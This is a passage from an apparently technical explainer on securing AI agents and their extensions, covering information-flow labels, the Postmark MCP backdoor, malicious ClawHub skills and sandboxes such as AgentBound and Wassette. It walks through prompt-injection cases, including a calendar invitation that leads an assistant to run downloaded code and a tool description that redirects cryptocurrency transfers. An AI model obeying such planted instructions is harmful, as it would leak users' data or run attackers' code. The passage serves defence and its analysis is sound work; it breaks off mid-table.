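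That zero is partly due to the set-up. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so no attack could arrive through a field that they had trusted by mistake. Someone who labels data for a real assistant doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use. Costa and colleagues also reviewed the results by hand and excluded three attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successes against FIDES, because the checks had blocked the action, the policy permitted it, or the attack had only altered some text.

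The policies in the test would still allow some altered text. An email might cause the second model to return an empty summary, for example, and the agent could send it. The policies would also allow the invoice with a false bank account number, unless they required the spreadsheet's contents to be trusted as well.

The protection also prevents agents from completing many legitimate tasks. The next table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o without an attack.

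| Environment | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Simple average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completes about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the plain agent under the same checks. But a user deciding whether to turn protection on would compare FIDES with the first column, and see completed tasks fall from 84% to 50%.

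Part of that loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes: it mixed up placeholders and read untrusted data it did not need. In the travel tasks, where the policy let many tools run even in an untrusted context, the checks did not hurt the plain agent, but FIDES did much worse. With o1, an OpenAI model with stronger reasoning, FIDES rose from 41% to 68% on these tasks. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably lose fewer tasks this way.

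The rule itself forbids the rest of the work, so a better model would not recover it. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for instance to schedule a payment. The right steps depend on what the agent reads in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks. A flow rule would block much of what an assistant does if it works through other people's instructions, but little if it mostly schedules and forwards.

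### Flow rules for MCP

SAMOS, which Ntousakis proposed in a master's thesis at Brown University, leaves the model and the host's planning unchanged. It is a gateway program that every call between the host and its MCP servers must pass through. Developers or administrators label each tool, rather than each piece of data, as high or low in confidentiality, with separate labels for what it reads and what it writes. The gateway then tracks a label for the whole session.

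The test is a single case study based on a known attack. A developer asks Claude Desktop to deal with the issues, or problem reports, in a public GitHub repository. One issue contains an instruction to read all the developer's repositories and add personal details to a public page. Without the gateway, the assistant reads a private repository and publishes what it finds. With SAMOS, reading the public issue marks the session as low, and the gateway blocks the assistant's later attempt to open the private repository.

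Ntousakis did not measure how often attacks succeeded or what share of tasks were completed, but the same rule would clearly block some legitimate work, such as a developer fixing a publicly reported bug in private code. Labelling whole tools also causes problems. One GitHub tool reads both public and private files, so its developer must either split it in two or have it report which kind of file it has opened.

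SAMOS's main labels might not have caught LayerX's calendar attack, because they record how secret data is but not who wrote it, and the attack causes harm before any secret leaves the computer. An administrator would need an extra rule, perhaps one based on SAMOS's optional labels for the programs a tool may execute.

Microsoft's work in 2026 comes closer to a usable product. Microsoft puts integrity and confidentiality labels in an existing MCP metadata field, so hosts that don't understand the labels can ignore them. GitHub's MCP server can now label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant for the command line, has an experimental setting that tracks these labels, but only for selected tools on GitHub's server. In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*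 (2026) announced that FIDES had become part of the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has not published task-completion figures for these versions.

Most MCP servers supply no labels. To add such a server through Microsoft's gateway, someone must describe the structure of each tool's output, write a function that assigns labels, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft suggests a shortcut based on hints that MCP tools can already carry, such as whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. But the server's developer supplies those hints and could falsify them. Ntousakis likewise assumes that the tools behave correctly, and a malicious local server can read the disk directly, regardless of labels.

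Other researchers are trying to make the tracking more precise, so that one untrusted email does not taint an entire session. *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists two systems from 2026. NeuroTaint follows outside influence through both the model and the conventional code around it, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources affected the sensitive arguments of a particular call.

### The calendar case under a flow rule

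Suppose Claude Desktop ran commands only on trusted requests. Ana asks it to check her calendar and take care of things, and her request is trusted. The calendar tool returns the "Task Management" event, which the host labels untrusted because an outsider sent the invitation. Reading the event makes Claude's context untrusted, so when Claude proposes to download the code through Desktop Commander, the host either refuses or shows Ana the command along with the invitation it came from.

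FIDES could handle the same request without showing the main model the event's text. A second model with no tools would read the event and pick from a short list of actions, such as accepting the meeting, declining it or proposing another time. The list would not include running a make file.

Now suppose Ana's colleague Ben has put the steps for a software release in a calendar event, and Ana asks Claude to run the steps in that event. If the host treats all event text as untrusted, the labels are the same as before, and the rule blocks the command. This time the rule is wrong to block it, because Ana specifically asked for those steps. The labels record who wrote the text, but not Ana's decision to follow it.

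A more detailed label would help. Costa and colleagues allow integrity labels that list everyone who could have written a piece of data, so the host could accept commands from events that only Ben can edit. But anyone who took over Ben's account could then run commands on Ana's computer. The host could instead ask Ana for approval, showing her the exact command and naming Ben's event as its source. Asking Ana seems better for something as powerful as a command line, and it interrupts her only when outside text is involved.

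### Never all three together

A simpler rule, which needs no labels, is that an assistant should never have access to private data, exposure to outside content and a way to send data out all at the same time. Archestra, which sells a competing control, lists these three conditions in its documentation, *Secure Agent with Microsoft Foundry*, under their common name, the "lethal trifecta". Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro gave The Decoder a stricter version, which adds long-term storage as a fourth condition and allows an agent only two of the four at once.

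Ana could follow the rule of three today by disconnecting either her calendar or Desktop Commander before using the other. Her calendar supplies both private data and outside text, and Desktop Commander can send data anywhere. Geordie AI recommends the same precaution to organizations that cannot yet run Claude Desktop in a virtual machine.

However, an email extension that can both read and send meets all three conditions by itself, so under the rule Ana would have to give up one of those functions. The rule also addresses only leaks, not other kinds of damage. For example, if Ana has one extension that reads web pages through a service that accepts only approved addresses, and another that can delete files, a hostile page may have no useful way to send data out but could still lead the assistant to delete her invoices.

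| Situation | Never all three together | Commands and deletions need a trusted context |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's invitation contains commands | Prevented, because the command runner is disconnected | Blocked, or Ana is asked |
| Ana wants to run the steps in Ben's event | Impossible in one session | Blocked, or Ana is asked |
| Ana checks her meetings, then runs her own build script | Impossible in one session | Allowed if the event text stays hidden from the main model |
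| A web page leads the assistant to delete files, with no way to send data out | Allowed | Blocked, or Ana is asked |

Microsoft's prototype applies the rule of three to what the agent has read rather than to which extensions are connected. An agent that has read both a public issue and private code may not post publicly, but one that has worked with only public or only private repositories can finish without interruption. With this approach, Ana could keep all her extensions connected and be interrupted only in sessions that meet all three conditions. She would need a host that tracks labels. Until she has one, it is safer to disconnect Desktop Commander before Claude reads her calendar.

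## Malicious packages: the Postmark server and the ClawHub skills

The calendar attack involved two legitimate extensions, but some extensions are themselves malicious. In September 2025, the publisher of a fake MCP server for the email service Postmark used it to copy its users' outgoing mail. In early 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious extensions to ClawHub, the extension market for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The Postmark package was harmless until an update, while most of the ClawHub extensions were harmful from the start, so a defence that works in one case can fail in the other.

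### One line in the Postmark server

Postmark delivers emails such as receipts and password resets for other companies' software. It had put the source code for its MCP server on GitHub, but says it had not published one on npm, the public registry from which most JavaScript developers install packages. The name `postmark-mcp` was therefore free on npm, and on 15 September 2025 a developer with the username phanpak uploaded a copy of the genuine code under it. The copy still listed its author as Jabal Torres, who works at Postmark according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*.

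Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp sent email as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line that blind-copied outgoing messages to an address at giftshop.club. Recipients can't see a blind copy, and the tool's reply to the assistant listed only the intended recipient and the subject. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code of version 1.0.18, which has the line in the ordinary sending tool but not in the tool for templated messages. The common description of the package as copying every email is therefore slightly too broad.

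Koi Security, which sells software for monitoring such packages, found the backdoor when its scanner flagged a change in behaviour in version 1.0.16 and its researchers read the code. The developer did not answer their questions but deleted the package from npm. Existing installations continued to copy mail after the deletion.

Koi Security warned that a tool like the Postmark server can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. By Snyk's timeline, this one became malicious after about two days. Users can't have relied on a long record, so they presumably trusted a familiar name, working code and a publisher with 31 other packages.

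The estimates of harm are also weak. Koi Security reported 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News reported 1,643 in total. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen daily, but only the download count behind that estimate was measured. Koi's researchers guessed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use and treated each as one organization sending 10 to 50 emails a day.

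### Skills: instructions as well as code

OpenClaw's extensions, called skills, are folders containing a file of plain-language instructions, `SKILL.md`, and sometimes scripts and reference material. When a skill's description fits the task, the agent loads the instructions into the model's context and may then follow them to read files, run commands or send messages. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 67,453 ClawHub skills, of which only about 10% include code files.

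A skill can therefore do harm without any code of its own. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes one such skill that routes the agent's financial queries through an attacker's server, which can record the user's portfolio identifiers and session tokens. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a skill has the same authority as the agent, so a malicious one can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

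Most of the ClawHub attacks used instructions to get a conventional malicious program onto the computer. In the campaign that Koi Security (2026) named ClawHavoc, a professional-looking skill page had a "Prerequisites" section listing something to install first. The instructions directed Windows users to download a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners could not open, and Mac users to paste a script into the Terminal. The script fetched Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal saved passwords, browser data, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a fake prerequisite in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub (86.3%), though a few large campaigns account for much of that sample.

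A few skills did contain harmful code. Two tools for the betting site Polymarket had a working search function with one line that fetched and ran a command from the attacker's server each time the user searched. A supposed weather skill read the agent's credentials file and sent its contents to an outside web address.

### How many skills were malicious

Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub at the start of February 2026. Oren Yomtov, a Koi researcher, did the work with his own OpenClaw agent and validated every finding. Koi judged 341 skills malicious, about 12%, and attributed 335 of them to ClawHavoc. Later academic papers, including *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), *MalSkills* (2026) and *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), used other samples and methods.

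| Source | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, early February | 2,857, all of ClawHub | 341 | Audit with an AI agent, each finding validated by a researcher |
| Koi Security, 16 February | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | Continued scanning |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | Narrowed to 4,287 candidates, then confirmed by observed behaviour |
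| *MalSkills* | A collection from seven registries | 400 | Software flagged 620; two researchers read each, and a third settled disagreements |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | An older copy of ClawHub | 76 | Manual confirmation of some of the flagged skills |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub, 31 May | 206 | A language model weighed scanner results and other evidence |

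These counts don't give a single rate or a reliable trend, because ClawHub removed skills between the dates and attackers republished the same skill under many names. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the security firm Antiy traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The meaning of "malicious" also varied between counts. One of the 206 skills in the last row openly helps agents get past the tests websites use to block bots. ClawHub may reasonably refuse to distribute that skill, but it doesn't attack the person who installs it.

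### The market's response and its scanners

At the time of the campaign, publishing on ClawHub required only a `SKILL.md` file and an account more than a week old. ClawHub first responded by adding a way for users to report skills, which Secure Blink dates to 2–3 February. Days later OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, would scan every skill. A language model would also read the instructions and scripts. ClawHub would approve skills judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones, block malicious ones, and repeat the scan daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that harmful instructions in ordinary language would not match any virus signature.

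By the end of May, ClawHub had added two more scanners. One searches text and code for dangerous patterns, and the other, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, assesses what a skill's instructions and declared abilities would let an agent do. A language model then gives the final verdict. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, found that the three scanners rarely agreed. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, all three flagged only 468. Of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, VirusTotal flagged 150, SkillSpector flagged 14, and 50 had no flag from any scanner.

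Some disagreement is expected because the scanners check for different things, but it makes the results hard to turn into a rule. Blocking every skill that any scanner flags would remove 53% of the market, including meeting-notes and health-data tools that openly state what they access. ClawHub's final verdict marks 25,504 skills, or 38%, as suspicious, and users have to decide about those themselves. Some harmful skills have also got past the checks. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries, including ClawHub, that claim to run security checks.

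### What MCP registries failed to check

The registries that list MCP servers had similar gaps in mid-2025. Li and Gao counted how often the weaknesses they had identified occurred.

| Weakness | Sample | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked credentials | 5,659 setup examples on one registry, mcp.so | The example contained a developer's GitHub access token | 9 tokens, 5 of them still valid |
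| Abandoned accounts | 1,379 dead links on four registries | Anyone could register the deleted GitHub account name | 212 links |
| Renamed accounts | Working links on the same four registries | The link still used an old account name that anyone could register | 304 accounts |
| Look-alike names | 408 groups of npm packages whose names differ only in additions such as `-mcp` | The packages in a group had different maintainers | 80.6% of groups |

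The first three rows describe opportunities for attack, not actual attacks. The last is even weaker evidence, because two honest developers can build servers for the same service and choose similar names. Li and Gao also manually checked 41 of the servers their scanner had reported as vulnerable and confirmed that 37 were. Hostile tool descriptions were much rarer than careless code. The scanner found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of them demonstrations.

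The gap in the Postmark case was simpler, because npm gave the name to the first person who asked for it. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) recorded a later case, an npm package that imitated the official MCP server for the Postgres database and sent data about the computer to an outside address as soon as npm installed it.

### Review, signatures and pinned versions

A reviewer who tested the first version of the Postmark server would have found a working email tool. Reading the code would not have exposed the impersonation, though asking Postmark about the publisher would have. Catching the line added later required examining the update, as Koi's researchers did. Catching such a change in Claude's directory, or any other that updates extensions automatically, also requires examining the updates.

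Review before listing would have worked better against ClawHavoc. A reviewer who saw a video-summary tool's page telling users to paste a command into the Terminal would have had good reason to reject it. But ClawHub grew from 2,857 skills to more than 67,000 in four months, which makes human review difficult, and automated review is much less reliable. *Do Not Mention This to the User* found that at most 1.1% of the skills flagged by code and text analysis alone were malicious, compared with 99.6% of those flagged when researchers also observed what the skills did. Koc and colleagues likewise consider running a skill in a sandbox the most accurate test, but one that is hard to apply to a whole marketplace.

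Signatures would not have exposed the added line, because the Postmark attacker published both the good and the bad versions and could have signed both. A signature would have helped only if the host had required Postmark's own key, in which case the host would have rejected even the first version. ClawHub's designers have proposed signing but had not implemented it by the end of May. Requiring signers to verify their identity would make it harder for one person to publish 677 malicious skills and then start again under a new name. Without that requirement, each of the twelve accounts could have signed its own malware.

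Pinning means the host runs one exact version until someone chooses another. Many MCP configurations instead start a server using `npx` with the tag "latest", which, as Li and Gao note, fetches the newest version from npm each time. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 of the Postmark server would never have received the blind-copy line, but someone who first installed the server two days later would have pinned the backdoor. Pinning also delays repairs, such as the fix for the quotation-mark flaw in Anthropic's Chrome extension, so somebody has to review and approve new versions promptly.

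Pinning most of the malicious ClawHub skills would only have preserved a version that was already malicious. Pinning also covers only the files in the package. ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each skill's files, but an attacker can change a script that the skill fetches from another website without altering that fingerprint. The two Polymarket skills got their commands from a server in this way.

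### Asking again after an update

A host could ask for consent again whenever an update changes what an extension does, but it would have to detect the change. Comparing tool names, descriptions and parameters would have missed the Postmark update, because according to Snyk the blind-copy line was the only notable difference between the code of versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18. Comparing the code would have revealed the line, but it would also have produced prompts for all the other updates. This publisher released more than fifteen versions in about three days, and few users would have read that many prompts.

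The prompt would be more useful if software first picked out important changes, such as a new recipient, network address or newly opened file. This is roughly how Koi's scanner found the backdoor. Checking for changes would not have helped with the ClawHavoc skills, which were already malicious when users first agreed to install them.

### Why limits on files and destinations missed the blind copy

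The Postmark server needed almost no access to the user's files. It received its access token and default sender as settings, and the assistant supplied the messages. A sandbox that blocked access to all the user's personal documents would have left both the email tool and the backdoor working.

File limits would have done more against some ClawHub skills. A sandbox around the weather skill could have kept it from opening the agent's credentials file, and enforced permissions like AgentBound's could restrict an MCP server in the same way. But the agent's limits apply to the fake prerequisite only if the agent runs its command inside the sandbox, not if a user pastes the command into their own Terminal.

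Egress control, usually a list of permitted destinations, would have blocked the weather skill's upload, and the Polymarket skills' connection to the attacker's server, provided the list covered the process that ran them. Against the Postmark backdoor it would have failed. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to email a supplier, and her sandbox lets the server connect only to Postmark:

1. The assistant calls the sending tool with the supplier's address, a subject and the text.
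2. The server adds the attacker's address to the blind-copy field and sends one request to Postmark.
3. The sandbox allows the request, because Postmark is on the list.
4. Postmark delivers one copy to the supplier and another to the attacker.

Ana's computer never connects to giftshop.club. Snyk advised affected organizations to block outgoing traffic to that domain, but this would not have stopped the copies, because Postmark's own servers delivered them. Claude Cowork had a similar problem with an approved destination. An approval prompt in step 1 would not have helped either, because it would have shown only the recipient the model had specified.

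Ana would also have lost a feature because of the list. The genuine-looking tool could attach a file from any web address the assistant supplied. If Postmark were the only permitted destination, those attachments would fail, and allowing every address would make the list pointless.

To prevent the theft, something outside the extension has to check who will receive each message. A broker could hold the Postmark token, accept a recipient, subject and text from the extension, and build the request itself. The extension could not then add a hidden recipient, as long as it had no other route to the network. The broker would need email-specific code and would do most of the extension's job, but that seems worth the effort for a service as sensitive as email. A company could also compare Postmark's delivery logs with the recipients its staff approved, but it would find the copies only after they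 had been sent.

### Local code and remote services

Researchers could find the Postmark backdoor because the server was local code. Snyk could compare versions and publish the full file after the developer had deleted the package. If phanpak had run the same tool as a remote server, users would have given their host only a web address. The operator could have added the blind copy at any time without changing the address, tool names or descriptions. Users could not have pinned a version, and researchers would have had no code to compare.

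A host can still save a remote server's tool descriptions and ask the user again if they change, though Li and Gao found that hosts fetched new descriptions without checking them. Comparing descriptions also misses changes to the server's code that leave the descriptions the same. The problem is older than MCP. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, which found that developers could change the service behind a skill after Amazon had approved it. It is not known how often operators of remote MCP servers make such changes.

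A remote server is still a reasonable choice when the company that runs it already holds the data. A Postmark customer who connects to Postmark's own server gives no new party access to their mail. A third party's remote server would receive both the messages and the token needed to send more. For a third party's extension, local code with a pinned version is safer if someone reads the code and a separate check covers where the mail goes.

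## AgentBound: declared permissions enforced on each server

AgentBound, a research prototype from the University of St. Gallen, limits what an extension can access while it runs, which reading its code and pinning its version do not. Each MCP server comes with a short list of the kinds of access it needs, called AgentManifest, and a separate program, AgentBox, starts the server in a container that blocks all other access (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, *AgentBound*, 2026). The design follows Android, which limits each app to the protected resources its developer has declared. Nothing enforces the manifest in an MCPB bundle in this way.

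Bühler and colleagues drew up a vocabulary of 18 permissions. They collected 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers and matched each use to the Android permissions it would require. They then compared the result with the permission system in macOS, dropped entries tied to phone hardware, merged near-duplicates and added a few that only desktop programs need.

| Group | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete |
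| System | Read environment variables, set them, run commands, manage processes |
| Network | Outgoing connections, incoming connections, Bluetooth |
| Devices | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | Location, notifications, read the clipboard, write to it |

Bühler and colleagues call these entries capabilities, but an entry such as `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` covers a kind of access rather than a particular file, so it is not a ticket in Hardy's sense. The user chooses the file or folder when the server starts. The prototype has detailed controls only for files, outgoing connections and environment variables, which are named settings that often contain access keys. A container can have either full access to a camera or microphone or none, and finer control would require a trusted companion program outside the container.

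### From source code to a refused request

Suppose the developer of Ana's invoice reader adopts AgentBound.

1. **Generation.** The developer runs AgentManifestGen, an AI agent that reads the server's code and documentation. It drafts the manifest five times, with a reason for every permission, and a second agent merges the drafts. Ordinary software rejects any entry that is not in the vocabulary.
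2. **Review.** The developer reads the result. If it includes network access that the invoice reader doesn't need, the developer deletes that line, then distributes the manifest with the server.
3. **Consent.** When Ana's assistant starts the server, it has to turn the general permissions into specific ones, and Ana approves them in a dialog. She approves folders that change from job to job each time. If the assistant asks for a kind of access missing from the manifest, AgentBox aborts.
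4. **Launch.** AgentBox creates a Docker container, shares the approved files into it and installs the server's package. It then looks up the numerical address of each approved website, allows connections to those addresses and blocks all others.
5. **Refusal.** An invoice contains a hidden instruction, and the model asks the server for `../.ssh/id_ed25519`. The server tries to open the file, but the container has no copy of Ana's key, so the attempt fails.

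Neither the model nor Ana has to recognize the last request as an attack. The server's code needs no changes either, because it runs inside the container.

### A policy for the invoice job

The invoice reader's manifest is short. It follows the format that Bühler and colleagues use for their own examples:

```json
{
  "description": "Reads invoices and writes one spreadsheet.",
  "capabilities": [
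    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.write"
  ]
}
```

A second server checks the supplier's website. Its manifest has one entry, `mcp.ac.network.client`. Ana then approves the following access:

| Server | Access | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | Read | `/Users/ana/Invoices`, read-only |
| Invoice reader | Write | `/Users/ana/Reports/amounts-due.csv` |
| Invoice reader | Network | None |
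| Website checker | Files | None |
| Website checker | Network | The supplier's site |

Saving can fail when a container shares only a single writable file, because many programs save by writing a temporary file and renaming it over the old one. Ana might have to give the server an otherwise empty output folder instead.

If the invoice reader is malicious, this policy stops it from accessing her login keys and tax records or contacting its author. It can still read every invoice and falsify the spreadsheet. It could also return invoice data to the assistant and instruct it to pass the data to the website checker, since AgentBound doesn't track data flows between permitted extensions. In this case, the website checker could send the data only to the supplier's site.

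In the prototype, however, AgentBox installs the server's package inside the container before it blocks the network, and Docker attaches shared folders when it creates a container. A hostile installation script could therefore probably read the invoices and send them out before the block took effect. The fake Postgres server of June 2026 also sent its data during installation. Installing the package beforehand, in a container without Ana's files, would prevent such a leak.

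Honest mistakes do much less damage under this policy. A faulty path check no longer exposes the home folder, and a link from the invoice folder to a private key doesn't work because the key's location doesn't exist inside the container. The server could still overwrite the spreadsheet with incorrect data.

AgentBound only partly contains prompt injection. It blocks hidden instructions to open the tax records or send data to an unknown website, but the false bank account number still reaches the spreadsheet.

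These restrictions apply to both servers only if Ana starts them through AgentBox. A file tool built into the assistant, or a third server started in the usual way, would still have the same access as Ana.

### How good the generated manifests are

To test the generator, Bühler and colleagues took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from PulseMCP, a directory of about 6,000, and could download 296. GPT-5 mini wrote the drafts and GPT-5 merged them. They ran the set twice, once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's full list. Both runs together cost $99.25, or about 17 cents a manifest.

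The second run checked for missing permissions. It produced a few phone-related entries, such as reading text messages, but these came from servers that control a connected phone by running commands, and the new vocabulary already has a permission for running commands. Bühler and colleagues conclude that their vocabulary is complete for real servers. However, the comparison could only reveal missing permissions that Android's list includes, and they acknowledge elsewhere that a new kind of server might need a new entry.

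The manifests also show how much access popular servers need. Outgoing network access appears in 83.1% of them, environment variables in 79.6%, reading files in 74.1% and writing files in 49.3%. At least 57% must therefore combine file reading with network access, the two permissions a server needs to steal a document. Most servers could not be restricted as tightly as Ana's invoice reader, which has no network access.

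Bühler and colleagues checked the manifests' accuracy in two ways. First, they sent 96 of them to the servers' developers as GitHub issues. Seventeen developers accepted the manifest, four rejected it, four were still discussing it, and 71 never replied. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is the share of acceptances among the 21 developers who gave a verdict, a small, self-selected group. One developer objected that the server only called an online service and did not need to read files. Another wanted the server to have access only to specific environment variables, which AgentBox arranges at launch.

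For the second check, two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand, spending eight hours each. The generated manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96.4%. That figure overstates how well the generator did, because it includes easy decisions, such as not giving most servers access to a microphone or Bluetooth. Of the 48 generated manifests, 28 matched exactly.

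Of the 29 differences, 23 were permissions that the generator had left out and six were ones it had added. An omission can stop a server from working, while an addition gives it access it doesn't need. The developers who replied had reported no omissions, so Bühler and colleagues calculated a recall of 100%, but the manual check suggests that developers reading a GitHub issue can overlook omissions. Bühler and colleagues also report a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96 for the manual check. These figures are hard to reconcile with the counts, since a generator that omits more permissions than it adds should normally have lower recall than precision.

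Nobody measured how many of the 296 servers still worked normally when confined by their generated manifests. That is the most important missing number for someone deciding whether to adopt AgentBound.

### Which attacks it stopped

Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server that steals a private login key. Without a sandbox, it succeeded. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and when file access was also restricted, it couldn't read the key. They then tested 14 servers from two public collections, with four from earlier research on MCP attacks and ten from a set built for security training.

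| Attack | Servers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A maps server and a weather server switch to an attacker's address | 2 | Blocked |
| Training servers misuse files, commands or other system resources, including one that changes its tool description after installation | 6 | Blocked |
| A time server's description tells the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through another server | 1 | Missed |
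| A messaging server has a flaw that lets text alter its database commands | 1 | Missed |
| Training servers inject text into the model without attacking a server | 2 | Missed |
| A training server has a flaw that doesn't involve system resources | 1 | Missed |
| A training server combines several attacks | 1 | Depends on the route |

AgentBox thus blocked eight of the 14, or 57%. The paper gives nine, which fits if the key-stealing server is included. The percentage depends on the collection tested, so it matters less than which kinds of attack AgentBox blocked. It blocked attacks that needed a forbidden file, command or address, and missed those that worked within the permissions.

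The cryptocurrency attack is an example of the second kind. The time server does nothing forbidden, but its description leads the model to put the attacker's address into a transfer. The wallet server then contacts the same service it always uses. The Postmark server's blind copy would also get through, because the server sent it through Postmark.

The test conditions also favoured AgentBox. The researchers wrote the manifests for the ten training servers by hand, checked the generated ones, and had a tester approve the right permissions at launch. A hurried user who approves access to the whole home folder would get much less protection. Whether people understand such requests is a separate question. As with any container, a flaw in Docker or the Linux kernel could let a malicious server escape.

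### What it costs to run

In tests of five servers on a MacBook and a Linux machine, the sandbox added between 89 and 433 milliseconds to a server's start-up time. Once a server was running, the average operation took 0.6 milliseconds longer on the Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux, which is negligible next to the time a language model takes to answer. The start-up figures leave out downloading and installing packages, so Ana might wait longer the first time she starts a server.

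She may find compatibility a bigger problem than speed. Docker containers run Linux, even on a Mac, so an extension that controls Mac applications through AppleScript, as Anthropic's Chrome and Apple Notes extensions did, could not work inside one. Desktop Commander would run its commands in the container and could access only the folders shared with it, which is safer but much more limited than what its users installed it for.

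### Brown's limits for each request

AgentBound applies the same limits to a server for as long as it runs, but the right limit can depend on the request. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a developer who asks an assistant to copy a settings file from another project and then publish the new project on GitHub. The assistant should publish the file if it contains only harmless settings but leave it out if it contains a secret key, so a fixed network rule gets one of these cases wrong.

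A prototype from Brown University combines two techniques. First, a program analyses a tool's code without running it and lists what the tool might do, such as write files or contact the network. This exposes side effects that the tool's description leaves out, for example when a file-writing tool also sends usage statistics to its developer. The analysis can't tell which file a tool will write, because that usually depends on the request. So the tool's developer also wraps each sensitive operation in a small sandbox. With every call, the assistant's software sends rules for that call, and the sandbox checks the actual path or address against them.

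Developers could forget to add a sandbox or fail to pass on the rules. The code analysis checks for both, and the assistant refuses a call with unprotected effects unless its policy explicitly allows them.

Adam and colleagues tried this on one server in three scenarios, each with a harmless version and a harmful one, for a total of six decisions. With no protection, the assistant allowed everything, so it got three right. A fixed sandbox around the whole server, built with Anthropic's sandboxing software, also got three right. Code analysis alone got five right, and the combination got all six. Adam and colleagues supplied the correct policy for each request, so the experiment doesn't test the harder job of working out what the user wants.

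The prototype analyses only servers written in Rust, whose strict rules make analysis easier. Bühler and colleagues cite a count that found 93.3% of MCP servers use JavaScript or Python. Adam and colleagues say the same approach can work for those languages, but with more false alarms. For a remote server, the user's computer would also need proof, based on special hardware, that the server is running the analysed program. Adam and colleagues' threat model covers careless or confused developers but excludes anyone who tampers with the server's machine or modifies the compiled program.

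According to the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's summary of a 2026 paper, Wu, Yang and colleagues also consider older permission systems inadequate for AI agents, and instead use machine learning to predict which data access a user would permit. Such predictions could supply the policies that the Brown prototype assumes it will be given, though wrong predictions would then be enforced too.

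### Wassette and WebAssembly

Microsoft's Wassette takes the opposite approach by using WebAssembly components, which have no ambient authority to remove. A component can use only the operations explicitly granted to it through WASI, the standard interface between WebAssembly components and the outside world.

Wassette is itself an MCP server. Ana would connect her assistant to it and load tools into it as components, each with its own policy. Microsoft's *Managing Permissions* says components have no access to files, networks or environment variables by default. She could let an invoice component read one folder and a website component reach only the supplier's address. Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) says developers can sign components, and compares the components' isolation to that of modern browser engines.

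This suits small tools. A component that converts invoice totals into another currency needs no file or network access, and Ana wouldn't have to think of every kind of access to forbid. But Wassette's policy, like AgentBound's, can't stop a component from misusing access that she has granted.

The main obstacle is that developers must rewrite existing MCP servers. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* acknowledges this and calls the move from servers to functions compiled as components a "significant paradigm shift". The project is exploring AI tools to help with the rewriting. Microsoft's older *What is Wassette?* also claims that components use memory more efficiently than containers, which is plausible, but AgentBound's measurements don't test it.

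### Plain containers

Ana could get much of AgentBound's protection without a manifest. Container launchers automate a command like the following, which she could also put in her assistant's configuration by hand:

```text
docker run -i --rm --network none \
  --mount type=bind,src=/Users/ana/Invoices,dst=/invoices,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/Users/ana/Reports/amounts-due.csv,dst=/amounts-due.csv \
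  invoice-reader:1.0.0
```

This starts a container from an image with the server already installed, which avoids the gap during installation. It shares the same folder and file, and switches the network off. But Ana has to know which options to write, and if she leaves out `--network none`, Docker will normally give the server internet access. Allowing a single website also takes more than one option, so Bühler and colleagues wrote their own firewall set-up.

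A container limits only the server's process. *IronCurtain*, a design for a personal assistant, also puts a single proxy between the agent and all its MCP servers that can check every action the agent requests. Such a proxy could compare the recipient of a cryptocurrency transfer with an approved list, which a container cannot do. The proxy could not detect a malicious server opening a file on its own, so the proxy and container complement each other.

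The approaches ask for very different amounts of work from developers and users:

| Approach | Changes to an existing server | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
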